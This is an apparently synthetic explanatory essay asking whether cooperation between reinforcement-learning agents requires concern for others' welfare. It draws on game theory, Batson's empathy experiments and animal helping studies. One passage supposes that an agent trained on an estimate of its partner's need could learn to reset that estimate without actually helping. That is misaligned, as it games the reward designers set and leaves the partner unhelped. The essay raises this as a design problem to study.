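# Does cooperation between learning agents require concern for each other's welfare?

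## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence research on cooperation between learning agents borrows heavily from game theory, economics and evolutionary biology. Learning agents are computer programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error. They raise an old problem: individuals who each pursue their own gain often end up worse off than if they had worked together. Some remedies change what an agent stands to gain or lose, through repeated dealings, reputations or binding agreements. Others change what the agent pursues, so that it treats another's welfare (how well things go for them) as a goal in itself.

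In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) reported that simulated agents shared food only when a partner's need became part of their own motivation, not when they merely observed it. They suggested that "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others" is a minimal requirement for prosocial behaviour, which is behaviour that benefits another.

The answer matters to anyone who builds AI agents that will have to deal with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists conflict and miscoordination among the dangers of groups of AI agents, and one of its case studies describes language-model agents among which cooperation failed to evolve. Concern here means giving positive weight to another's welfare for its own sake. If cooperation requires concern, builders must put it into every agent or find a way for it to develop. If incentives are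 enough, builders can leave the agents' aims alone and work on the rules around them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme of the second kind. It takes agents' basic preferences as given and looks for joint gains in better understanding, communication, commitments and institutions. It leaves the task of making a machine's preferences match what a person intends largely to the separate field of AI alignment.

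### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through rewards instead of worked examples. At each time step, the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Learning adjusts the policy so that the agent more often takes actions that tend to bring high reward.

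The next reward is not the only one that counts. Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 3 per step is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. With γ = 0, the same stream is worth 3, because only the immediate reward counts. Yoshida and Man set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away still counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. An agent with a γ this high can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and much of the case for cooperation without concern depends on this.

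The designer chooses an agent's reward, so the obvious way to account for another agent's welfare is to include it in that reward. A self-interested learner is an agent that learns only from its own reward. The term refers only to the training signal and is not a judgment of the agent's character.

When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on what all of them do, and the best policy for each can change as the others learn. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, sort these situations by their rewards. Agents may share a single reward, as a team does. Their rewards may sum to zero, as in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Or the situation may be mixed-motive, meaning that individual rewards partly agree and partly conflict. Two players in a zero-sum game have no room to cooperate, but such games are a small share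 of those possible. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two options each. When payoffs are reduced to rankings, there are 144 distinct games of this kind, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

### A dilemma in four numbers

Cooperation is difficult in social dilemmas, which are mixed-motive games where each agent has a selfish reason to defect although all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Agents A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

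| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both are self-interested learners with no memory of earlier rounds. When B cooperates, A earns 2 more by defecting (5 against 3). When B defects, A earns 1 more by defecting (1 against 0). Trial and error therefore pushes A towards defection whatever B does, and it pushes B the same way. They end up with 1 each, a joint total of 2, when mutual cooperation would have given them a total of 6. Neither has made a mistake in pursuing its own payoff, and better learning would only get them to this outcome sooner. Memory changes the problem because an agent that will meet the same partner again may lose more in later rounds than it gains by defecting now.

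Real social dilemmas rarely consist of a single choice between two options. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a richer dilemma, a game called Clean Up. Five players share a small grid world with an orchard and a river, and each earns one point for every apple it picks. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Cleaning the river helps everybody, but it takes time away from picking and earns the cleaner nothing directly, so each player is tempted to stay in the orchard and let someone else clean.

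Hughes and colleagues write that, in many earlier experiments, unmodified self-interested agents starting from scratch did not learn to cooperate in such dilemmas. This gives Yoshida and Man's claim some support from outside their own tasks. The support is limited because the modifications that did produce cooperation included reciprocity (cooperating only if the other has cooperated) as well as preferences about how others fare.

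### Cooperation, prosocial behaviour and uncompensated help

Much of the disagreement about whether cooperation needs concern comes from running together things that have different answers.

Cooperation is behaviour that leaves the parties jointly better off than if each had taken its best selfish action. Clean Up players who take turns cleaning the river are cooperating, and they can all benefit. Prosocial behaviour is anything that benefits another, whatever the motive, so a player who cleans only to be seen cleaning still behaves prosocially. Uncompensated help benefits another but leaves the helper with a loss that nobody ever makes up. Yoshida and Man's simplest task comes close to a pure case, because one agent can pass food to a partner that cannot act and so cannot return the favour.

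The categories overlap, as the payoffs above show. If A cooperates with a partner, B, that is certain to defect, in a game the two will never play again, A loses 1 point (0 instead of 1) and B gains 4 (5 instead of 1). The act is cooperative because it raises the joint total from 2 to 5. It is also uncompensated help, and A cannot benefit from it however far ahead it looks. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points instead of 1, so a selfish agent would benefit from it if it could find a way to reach it.

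This exposes a gap in the original argument. Yoshida and Man draw a conclusion about prosocial behaviour in general, but in their simplest experiment the partner cannot repay help. Such evidence bears much more on uncompensated help than on cases where two agents can each make the other better off.

Definitions also differ on whether they include motive. Engelhardt (2025), in *Prosociality meta-analysis in non-human mammals and birds*, defines prosocial behaviour by the intention to benefit another and does not require the actor to sacrifice anything. Such a definition makes the claim that prosocial behaviour needs a motive to benefit others almost true by stipulation. Leaving motive out of the definition means the claim could be false, and so makes it worth testing.

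### Two meanings of "intrinsic motivation"

In psychology, people have an intrinsic motivation for an activity when they do it for its own sake, as when a child draws because she likes drawing rather than only to win a prize. An intrinsic motivation to help suggests that someone wants the other person to be well and would still want it if the thanks and favours stopped.

Reinforcement learning researchers use the same phrase in a much weaker sense. As Hughes and colleagues explain, it normally refers to any interpretable term that a designer adds to the reward function. The agent learns from this term together with the reward from its environment, such as a reward for collecting apples. Mathematically, this is ordinary reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, but researchers interpret the added term as a mechanism inside the agent.

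Several such terms have produced cooperation in Clean Up. One penalises an agent when its average reward rises too far above the others'. Another has the agent seek a particular ratio between its own reward and the rewards of others. A third pays a bonus when the agent's actions have a large effect on what others do next, whether or not the effect is good for them. Hughes and colleagues added a term for reputation, which mainly penalises an agent for being seen to contribute less than its peers. They describe intrinsic motivations as a way to make selfish agents "care about one another", but this is looser than concern, because an agent rewarded for influence or reputation need not give any weight to how the others fare.

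So "cooperation needs intrinsic motivation", in the engineers' sense, is a far weaker statement than "cooperation needs concern". The ambiguity of "intrinsic" is easy to miss in this literature. Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), the earlier workshop version of the food-sharing work, uses the word in its title. Its agents are intrinsically motivated in the engineers' sense, because the designers added the partner's need to the quantity each agent tries to reduce. Whether they are intrinsically motivated in the psychologists' sense depends on what counts as concern.

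### What a "minimal requirement" would be

The concern weight w is how much an agent values one unit of another's welfare relative to one unit of its own. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and an agent with w = 1 values the two equally.

The most natural reading is that concern is necessary, so agents do not cooperate when w = 0. A single well-documented case of self-interested learners that reliably cooperate would refute this claim. Yoshida and Man seem to intend something like it, though elsewhere in the paper they limit it to agents motivated to regulate their own internal state.

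The necessity claim is harder to refute for some kinds of behaviour than for others. When cooperation benefits both sides, the arithmetic of reward doesn't rule out a counterexample. Uncompensated help is a harder case. If helping reduces an agent's reward, and neither later benefits nor another part of its reward makes up for the loss, then helping lowers the agent's return, and a learner that fully maximises its return will stop doing it. A counterexample would have to come from an agent that doesn't fully maximise its return, for instance one that carries over a habit from situations in which helping did benefit it, or from an agent with some other built-in reward, such as the one for reputation.

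A stronger claim is that concern is sufficient for cooperation. An agent with w above 0 that still fails to cooperate would refute this. It might fail because it cannot tell what its partner needs or cannot reach the partner in time. Sanyal (2026) found such a case in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, a small follow-up to Yoshida and Man. When the agents needed more energy to stay alive, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue.

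The remaining reading is quantitative and concerns the smallest w that is enough for cooperation. A claimed minimum is wrong if agents cooperate at a lower w, and there is no single minimum if the threshold varies by task, as it seems to. Sanyal put the switch to sharing at about 0.91 in a one-step task, while 0.25 was already enough in a longer task with light energy demands. Yoshida and Man compared agents without coupling to agents with w = 0.5, which is too few values to locate a threshold.

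A test of the necessity claim also has to deal with the other explanations for cooperative behaviour:

- Shared reward: the designer adds other agents' reward to an agent's own, so that helping scores directly. (This may be a way of building concern and not a rival to it.)
- Observing others: an agent that can see a partner's need learns to respond to it, with no change in what it pursues.
- Reciprocity: an agent cooperates with those who have cooperated, either with it or with third parties, because defection would cost it later.
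- Contracts: a binding agreement makes defection impossible or expensive, as when one driver makes room for another only on a firm commitment to keep moving.
- Common fate: the agents stand or fall together, so that a helper protects itself.
- Imitation: an agent copies cooperative behaviour without working out whether it pays.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Game theory is the best tool for showing what is possible. A proof can establish that cooperation is stable among agents with no concern for each other's welfare, given certain payoffs and enough patience, but not that a learner starting from random behaviour will ever reach it. Hughes and colleagues note that game-theoretic models usually lack a formal account of the environment in which agents meet, and that evolutionary versions, which follow how strategies spread through a population, leave out individual trial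 and error.

Simulations include learning and let the experimenter set w exactly, so one clean success at w = 0 is enough to refute the necessity claim. Failures at w = 0 are much weaker evidence for it. Self-interested learners may fail because the algorithm is weak, because training was too short, or because the task offers no selfish return on helping. The food-sharing task has this last problem. By Yoshida and Man's analysis, eating always serves the selfish agent best, so it was predictable without any training that the agent would not share. Sanyal acknowledges that the equivalent failure in the follow-up does not rule out that observation could support helping in richer systems, because without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's score.

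People and animals may really have concern for others, but experimenters cannot set their w to zero, so researchers have to infer motive from how behaviour changes with the conditions. Hughes and colleagues found that human groups did well at Clean Up when players could tell who was who, and failed when everyone was anonymous. That looks more like reputation than concern for the other players, who needed apples just as much when anonymous. But Hughes and colleagues stop short of claiming that reputation must be what drives people in the game.

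Language models are harder still to assess. They learn from a great deal of human writing about helping, bargaining and cheating, then go through further training whose rewards outsiders seldom see, so outsiders cannot determine w directly. An experimenter can vary the payoffs and instructions and watch what the model does, but this gives good evidence about behaviour and rather poor evidence about what produces it. Deployed systems involve real stakes and real partners, but experimenters have less control over them. Training, instructions and incentives also differ between systems, and incident reports mostly record failures.

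## What counts as concern, and how people and animals are tested for it

A person who takes a neighbour to hospital may want the neighbour to get well, or may want a lift in return next month. An onlooker would see the same trip either way. Philosophers separate the two motives by asking whether the desire for the other's good is ultimate or instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* sets out the standard account, on which a desire is instrumental if someone has it because she believes that satisfying it will lead to something else she desires. If she wants an espresso and thinks the best place for one is on Main Street, she comes to want to go to Main Street. Chains of instrumental desires must end in ultimate desires, which people hold for their own sake, because otherwise the chains would run in a circle or go on for ever.

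Egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Their opponents hold that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for another's well-being, which is what philosophers usually mean by altruism. Refuting egoism does not establish altruism. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that a vengeful person may want somebody else harmed, which is neither self-interest nor goodwill. People may also have ultimate desires to do their duty or to obey God, and somebody who helps purely from duty is neither self-interested nor altruistic in this sense.

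Biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that lowers an organism's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and raises another's. The philosophers Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that each kind of altruism can occur without the other. An organism with no mind can be altruistic in the biologist's sense. A mother with an ultimate desire for her child's welfare is altruistic in the philosopher's sense, even though helping the child raises her own fitness. Natural selection may well have given her that desire because it spread her genes, but she does not want her child to do well in order to spread them. Likewise, the origin of a machine's goal does not determine whether the machine holds that goal for its own sake.

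### Four learning agents

Concern in a learning agent is the counterpart of desiring another's good for its own sake. Suppose agent A has food and its partner B needs some. B's need could affect A's internal processing in four ways.

**A observes B's need but does not value it.** A's inputs include B's energy level, but its reward depends only on its own energy level. Yoshida and Man call this cognitive empathy, which is not concern under any definition. The information can change A's behavior only where B's condition affects A's reward, and it is as useful for exploiting B as for helping.

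**The designer adds B's reward to A's.** A is now rewarded when B does well, in proportion to the weight w. The fact that a designer chose the weight doesn't rule out concern, since a mother's love was also put there, by natural selection. A better objection is that A pursues only its own reward, and B's welfare is a means to increasing it. This is the machine version of hedonism, the kind of egoism on which people ultimately desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. As a general argument, though, it would rule out concern in every reinforcement learner, whatever the learner did, because they all have rewards. No experiment would then bear on the matter. It is more useful to give A a way to raise its reward without helping B. If A takes it, A was pursuing the reward.

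The reward is also distinct from the trained agent, because it shapes A during training and only a policy remains afterwards. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argued in 2015 that some human helping comes from a habitual system, which repeats whatever was rewarded in the past and can continue after the rewards stop. A trained program might likewise pass food because doing so used to score well, without representing B's welfare at all. Since a positive w in the reward formula shows only what the designer trained for, tests of behaviour are needed to find out what the training produced.

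**A estimates B's welfare and values the estimate.** Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built agents that do this. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, applies that model to what it sees another agent do, and gives the result weight in its own learning. If the two agents are rewarded for different things, the estimate is only what A would have received in B's place. An agent rewarded for apples would estimate that B benefits from eating apples, even if apples do nothing for B. People make the same mistake about what is good for someone else when they choose bad presents. The more serious weakness is that A's reward depends on the estimate, so anything that raises the estimate rewards A, even if B is no better off.

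If agent A learns that agent B's welfare predicts its own reward, perhaps because B, once fed, finds food for both, A comes to assign a high value to situations in which B is well. On the standard account, this value is instrumental and so does not count as concern. But in 2019 Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argued that learning from reward can produce new desires as well as new beliefs about means, so a person rewarded for wanting others to be well may end up wanting it for its own sake. They count this as a "non-classical" form of altruism, with an unselfish object and a selfish source.

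Breaking the link between B's welfare and A's reward would show whether such a shift has happened in a program. Suppose A loses 1 point by feeding B, and B gives back 2 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, feeding B is worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to A. If B stops giving points back, feeding it is worth −1. An agent that plans ahead and knows of the change will stop feeding B at once, and one that learns by trial and error will stop after enough losses. If A knows that B no longer gives points back, is still learning, and keeps feeding B anyway, B's welfare has probably become a goal in itself. A has to be still learning for the test to work, because a program with its learning switched off will keep feeding B whatever its motive was.

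On a functional reading, whether A is concerned for B depends on the role B's welfare plays in what A does. The agent whose reward includes B's reward and the agent that values an estimate of B's welfare both qualify, provided that the trained policy responds to B's welfare and keeps doing so when an easier way to get the same reward is available. The agent that only observes B does not qualify. The agent that helps because it expects something in return qualifies only if it keeps helping after the return stops.

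On the standard account, altruism requires an ultimate desire but not an emotion. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose experiments dominate this field, wrote in a reply about helping by children and other primates that he does not claim empathy is the only source of altruistic motivation (Batson 2009). A stricter reading might also require felt emotion. Batson describes empathy as feeling sympathetic, compassionate, warm and the like, but what Yoshida and Man call affective empathy is one number added to another, and nothing in their equations requires a feeling.

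Another strict requirement is that the agent's values be stable, meaning that its weight on B's welfare survives hard circumstances and further training. A designer can change that weight, w, from 0.5 to 0 by editing one line. Stability matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent, but it comes in degrees, and human concern also weakens under pressure. The functional reading is better for testing whether cooperation needs concern, because an experimenter can switch the weight on and off and observe the effect.

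### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson and his collaborators have spent about four decades trying to infer from people's behaviour why they help. Their empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy evokes motivation with an ultimate goal of benefiting "the person for whom empathy is felt" (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). It is fairly well established that people who feel empathy help more. Most of the older experiments were small, but William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link in 2018 in a preregistered study with 680 online participants. However, the link is only weak evidence about motive, because watching somebody suffer is unpleasant and a person might help just to relieve their own discomfort.

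To separate concern for someone who is suffering from the wish to relieve one's own distress, Batson gave some people a way to relieve their distress without helping. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), he and his colleagues had 44 female students watch what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks, but was in fact a recording of an actor. Elaine was visibly suffering, and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew they could go home if they refused, while others knew they would have to watch eight more rounds. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different.

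If people help to relieve their own distress, those who can walk out should help less, however much empathy they feel. If they want Elaine's suffering to end, walking out achieves nothing, and an open door should make no difference. These are the shares of students who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

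Most of the students with little empathy left when they could, as the relief explanation predicts. The students with high empathy stayed and helped. Each group had only about 11 women, so one woman choosing differently would change her group's percentage by about nine points. But Batson's team ran six experiments of this type, with two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need, and nearly all gave the same result.

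In the exception, the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even people who reported a lot of empathy left when leaving was easy. Batson's explanation is that they felt concern, but it was weaker than their fear of pain. This is reasonable, since any finite weight on someone else's welfare can be outweighed. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute with cases where people refuse to help, because their concern can always be said to have been too weak.

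Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein both pointed out in 1991 that the escape test tacitly assumes that leaving the room ends the distress. Someone who walks away from her own mother in agony expects to stay upset. If the high-empathy students expected to remain distressed about Elaine after they left, then helping was their only way to get relief, and the relief explanation predicts the same results as concern. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected forgetting to be comparatively easy. This is the best available answer to the objection, at least for strangers met in a laboratory.

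Fear of disapproval is no better an explanation. Jim Fultz, Batson and others had students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet, then offered them a chance to spend time with her. In one version, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody, including Janet, would know if they declined. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those told to read objectively, even when their choice was secret.

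Cialdini and colleagues (1997) posed a more radical challenge, arguing that people help others because they feel a sense of oneness with them. If a helper no longer tells herself apart from the victim, then in helping the victim she is just helping herself. They measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how readily they would use the word "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither measure shows that people believe they are literally the same person as someone else, which the argument requires them to believe. Batson's group also repeated the work with a modified method and found that empathy did matter. A similar worry arises about an agent whose drive includes its partner's, since the partner's need has in a sense become its own. But in Yoshida and Man's game, the two agents' energy levels stay separate, and an agent's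 eating does not raise its partner's energy.

Batson designed none of his experiments to exclude some other explanations. Believers may help because they think God sees inside the sealed envelope. People may help because their culture has a rule about helping and they have an ultimate desire to follow it. Or they may help out of habit, with no ultimate desire involved. The evidence is therefore strong against the claim that relief explains all human helping, but weaker as proof of concern.

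The low-empathy column matters just as much for the claim that help requires concern. Nearly two thirds of the students with little empathy for Elaine agreed to take painful shocks for her when refusing meant watching her receive more of them. They got no material compensation for helping, and their behaviour fits relief of their own distress. An experimenter could make this help more or less common by making it harder or easier to leave.

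### Rats, monkeys and cleaner fish

Small children and other animals can't answer questionnaires about sympathy, so researchers observe whether they help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room, unprompted, to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Slightly older children seem to help less after being rewarded for it, which would be unexpected if they were helping for rewards. But the children may have been praised for helping many times before, and these studies control for selfish motives far less thoroughly than Batson's do.

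Yoshida and Man modelled their food-sharing game on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who separated two brown capuchin monkeys with a mesh and gave food to only one. The monkey with food let the other have some. Unlike the simulated partner, a capuchin can return the favour. De Waal titled his 2000 follow-up study *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*. So the monkeys' sharing may depend a good deal on how the partner behaves, which the simulation leaves out.

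The best-known animal experiment on helping a partner in distress is Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason's *Helping a cagemate in need* (2011), which put a free rat into an arena with its cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could tip the door over from outside, though it took about a week to learn how. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were regularly opening the door within minutes. Of the 40 control rats, which faced an empty tube, a toy rat or an unrestrained cagemate behind a screen, only 5 did so. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both doors about equally fast. They ate 3.5 chips on average and left the rest to the cagemate, while rats with no cagemate present ate 4.8.

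Opening the door also gives the free rat company, which rats enjoy. To exclude this motive, the experimenters made the tube open into a separate arena, so that the freed rat could not reach its rescuer. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate but gradually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. However, all nine had already spent 12 days in the ordinary set-up, where opening the door did bring company. Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, started with the separated version and found that free rats did not learn to release the trapped rat. Over time, trapped rats often went back into the tube after being released, which would be odd if the tube distressed them. Free rats that had learned to open the door also kept opening it when this released nobody. On this account, the trapped rat first leaves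 the tube because it fears new places, and once that fear fades, both rats are only seeking contact.

Later work leaves little doubt that rats release cagemates. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the door. The rats then opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than when nothing was behind it. Researchers disagree about why rats do this. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given a drug that reduces anxiety stopped freeing cagemates but still opened a tube for chocolate. Rats that wanted company would be expected to open both. The same paper cites an experiment in which rats opened a door for a companion stuck in a pool of water but left it shut when the pool was dry.

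These results count against social contact as the whole explanation, but they do not favour concern over relief. A drug that calms the helper removes the distress that the relief explanation says the helper is trying to end, but it may also dull sympathy, so the result fits either motive. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues took empathy to be the likely motive and saw their results as strong evidence that it has biological roots. But they conceded that nobody can prove what moves an animal that cannot speak. The explanation they called most parsimonious was that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", which leaves both motives open. Their arena also lacked the easy escape in Batson's experiments, since a free rat could keep away from the tube but could not leave the trapped rat behind. The obvious next experiment is to give the free rat a comfortable exit.

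Behaviour that looks like sympathy is weak evidence of concern on its own. Ants will dig and bite at whatever is holding a trapped nestmate, but few people would infer that they are moved by its plight. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue by ants, describes what the rats did as strikingly similar.

By contrast, Joan Silk and colleagues found in 2005 that chimpanzees did not help others get food even when they lost nothing by helping. A chimpanzee could choose an option that delivered food only to itself, or one that delivered the same food to itself and a second portion to the enclosure next door. The chimpanzees were no more likely to pick the generous option when a familiar chimpanzee was in that enclosure than when it was empty. The test is very sensitive because the chooser gives up nothing by being generous, so even slight concern should affect the choice, provided that the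 chimpanzee understands the apparatus and notices its neighbour. Warneken and his colleagues did find some spontaneous helping by chimpanzees in other tasks, so the indifference may be specific to food. Chimpanzees still cooperate with relatives and with partners that reciprocate, which suggests that much cooperation can coexist with very little general concern.

Cleaner fish are a clearer example. These small reef fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, which benefits both. But cleaners prefer to eat the client's protective mucus, which harms the client. Clients respond to a bite by chasing the cleaner or swimming off. In 2005, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether these responses are enough to make cleaners feed against their preference. They replaced the client with a plastic plate carrying prawn, which cleaners like, and fish flakes, which they like less. Whenever a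 cleaner took prawn, the experimenters used a lever to make the plate chase it or withdraw. After six learning trials, the cleaners had shifted markedly towards the flakes. A plastic plate has no welfare to be concerned about, so the threat of being chased or losing the meal was enough by itself. This kind of control by the partner accounts for a real case of mutually beneficial cooperation between species. It would not work for a partner that can neither leave nor retaliate, such as the one in the food-sharing game.

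### An agent that can look away

Batson's design carries over to a learning agent almost unchanged. Suppose that A tries to keep its drive low, and that its drive rises when it perceives need in B:

drive = A's own need + w × the need that A perceives in B

When B is out of sight, the second term is zero. Let B's need be 4 and w be 0.5, so that the sight of B adds 2 to A's drive. Feeding B removes the need and costs A 0.5. Moving out of sight for good costs A some amount e. The gains are then:

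- feeding B: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5
- moving away: 2 − e

A moves away whenever e is below 0.5, that is, whenever leaving is easier than helping. The weight w does not affect this choice because it changes both gains equally. Doubling it to 1, for example, raises each by 2. An agent that is more sensitive to the distress it perceives has a stronger reason to do something, but no stronger reason to help rather than leave.

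Now suppose the second term is B's actual need, whether or not the agent sees it. The agent loses e by moving away and gains nothing, while feeding B still gains it 1.5, so it feeds B however small e is. Here w does matter, because below 0.125 the weighted benefit to B is less than the 0.5 the agent loses by feeding it. Batson's students who refused the worst shocks may likewise have given the other person's welfare too little weight to outweigh the shocks.

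An agent that helps for the sake of repayment differs from both. It disregards B's need as such, and leaving matters to it only if leaving would forfeit the repayment. The three motives therefore predict different behaviour:

| What A pursues | A must keep perceiving the need | A has a cheap, lasting way not to perceive it | B can no longer repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's welfare | feeds B | feeds B | feeds B |
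| Relief from perceived need | feeds B | moves away | feeds B if it cannot leave |
| Repayment | feeds B if repaid | feeds B if repaid | stops once it learns of the change |

The entries assume that feeding B is worth its cost to an agent with the motive in question.

Looking away gains A little unless it lasts. In Yoshida and Man's scheme, reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next. With the scale set to 1, looking away gives A a reward of 2, but if A has to look back ten steps later and finds B still hungry, the drive rises again and A loses 2. At their discount factor of 0.99, that later loss is equivalent to losing about 1.81 now, so the net gain is roughly 0.19. An agent tested only on short absences may therefore look more caring than it is, because it has little to gain by looking away.

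Memory raises the same difficulty for machines that Hoffman and Hornstein raised for people. If A retains its last estimate of B's need after B is out of view, moving away doesn't lower the estimate, so A will feed B even when it can easily leave. It then behaves exactly like an agent that pursues B's welfare. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to make forgetting easy, as Stocks did, for instance by offering A an action that resets its estimate of B's need to zero without feeding B. Training on the estimate rewards A for taking that action whenever it is easier than feeding B, while training on B's actual welfare does not. A designer can supply the actual welfare in a simulation. Outside simulations, as Mohamed and colleagues note, another agent's reward is rarely observable, so designers will mostly have to train on estimates and find some other way to stop agents from lowering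 the estimate without meeting the need.

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents never faced this choice. In their tasks, an agent cannot remove its partner's need from its own drive, so it can lower that part of the drive only by feeding the partner. Every coupled agent is therefore in the position of the students who had to keep watching Elaine, where concern for the other and a wish to relieve one's own distress both lead to helping.

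## When game theory allows cooperation without concern, and how much concern is enough

Uncompensated help lowers the helper's return, so an agent that maximises its return has no reason to give it. Suppose that helping agent B lowers agent A's return by c and raises B's welfare by b. If A is concerned for B and gives B's welfare a weight of w, helping is worth wb − c to A, so A helps once w reaches c/b. For example, if helping lowers A's return by 1 and raises B's welfare by 4, the weight needed is 0.25. A better strategy can't lower this threshold, because there is no later move for it to influence.

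When help is uncompensated, Yoshida and Man's claim almost follows from arithmetic alone. Game theory adds more when B can respond to what A does.

### Meeting again

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose two self-interested agents play this game repeatedly, and both cooperate until either one defects, then defect forever.

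With a discount factor of γ, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now brings 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, that is, when γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At Yoshida and Man's γ of 0.99, cooperating is worth 300 and defecting 104. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, in which case 0.5 describes a game that lasts only two rounds on average. The threat is also credible, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Both have w = 0 throughout, so cooperation can be stable without concern.

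The result depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) explain this by backward induction, the usual argument. In a known final round, defecting can't jeopardize later cooperation, so both agents defect. Since they will defect in the final round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis, Du and colleagues also note that shirking can be hard to detect, and that players will shirk if they can avoid punishment.

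Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for defecting is gentler. Under tit-for-tat, each agent copies its partner's last move, so an exploiter can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Always cooperating does at least as well as this only when γ is at least 2/3.

Some concern makes the threat of permanent defection work at lower levels of patience. If both agents have w = 0.2, the γ they need falls from 0.5 to about 0.37. Above w = 0.25, however, concern makes the threat empty, because an agent facing a permanent defector would rather cooperate. Its partner's gain of 4, multiplied by w, is then larger than its own loss of 1. The agents could still support cooperation with a different punishment, such as one in which the offender has to keep cooperating while the other defects.

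### Why an equilibrium may never be learned

The two strategies above form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. This doesn't explain how the agents would come to use them. Willis and colleagues point out that repetition adds cooperative equilibria but does not remove the bad ones. Always defecting is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever γ is. By the folk theorem, infinitely repeated games have infinitely many equilibria, and players may disagree about which they prefer.

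Learners that start from random behaviour have difficulty learning to cooperate. Against a partner that chooses at random, defecting earns 3 per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so each learner first learns that defecting earns more. Reciprocating is worthwhile only if the partner responds to it, and at this stage the partner doesn't.

Exploration also makes cooperation harder to sustain, because learning agents have to try actions they currently think are worse, and a single trial defection sets off the permanent punishment. If each agent experiments with defection in 5 per cent of rounds, the chance that neither defects in 20 rounds is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even so, simulated agents can learn reciprocity under some conditions.

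Agents that give enough weight to their partner's welfare avoid this problem, because cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, and ordinary trial and error leads towards it from any starting point. This is the best theoretical argument for building concern into learning agents, but it shows only that concern makes cooperation easier to learn, not that concern is necessary.

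### How much weight a single round needs

In the one-shot game, the w at which A starts to cooperate depends on what B does. If B cooperates, A gains 2 by defecting and B loses 3, so A cooperates once w reaches (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. If B defects, A loses 1 by cooperating and B gains 4, so A cooperates once w reaches 1/4. When w is above 2/3, cooperation is A's dominant strategy.

At weights between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In the stable outcomes, one agent cooperates and the other exploits it, for a joint payoff of 5 instead of the 6 that mutual cooperation would give. Yoshida and Man gave their coupled agents a weight of 0.5, which falls in this range and so would be too low for mutual cooperation in this game.

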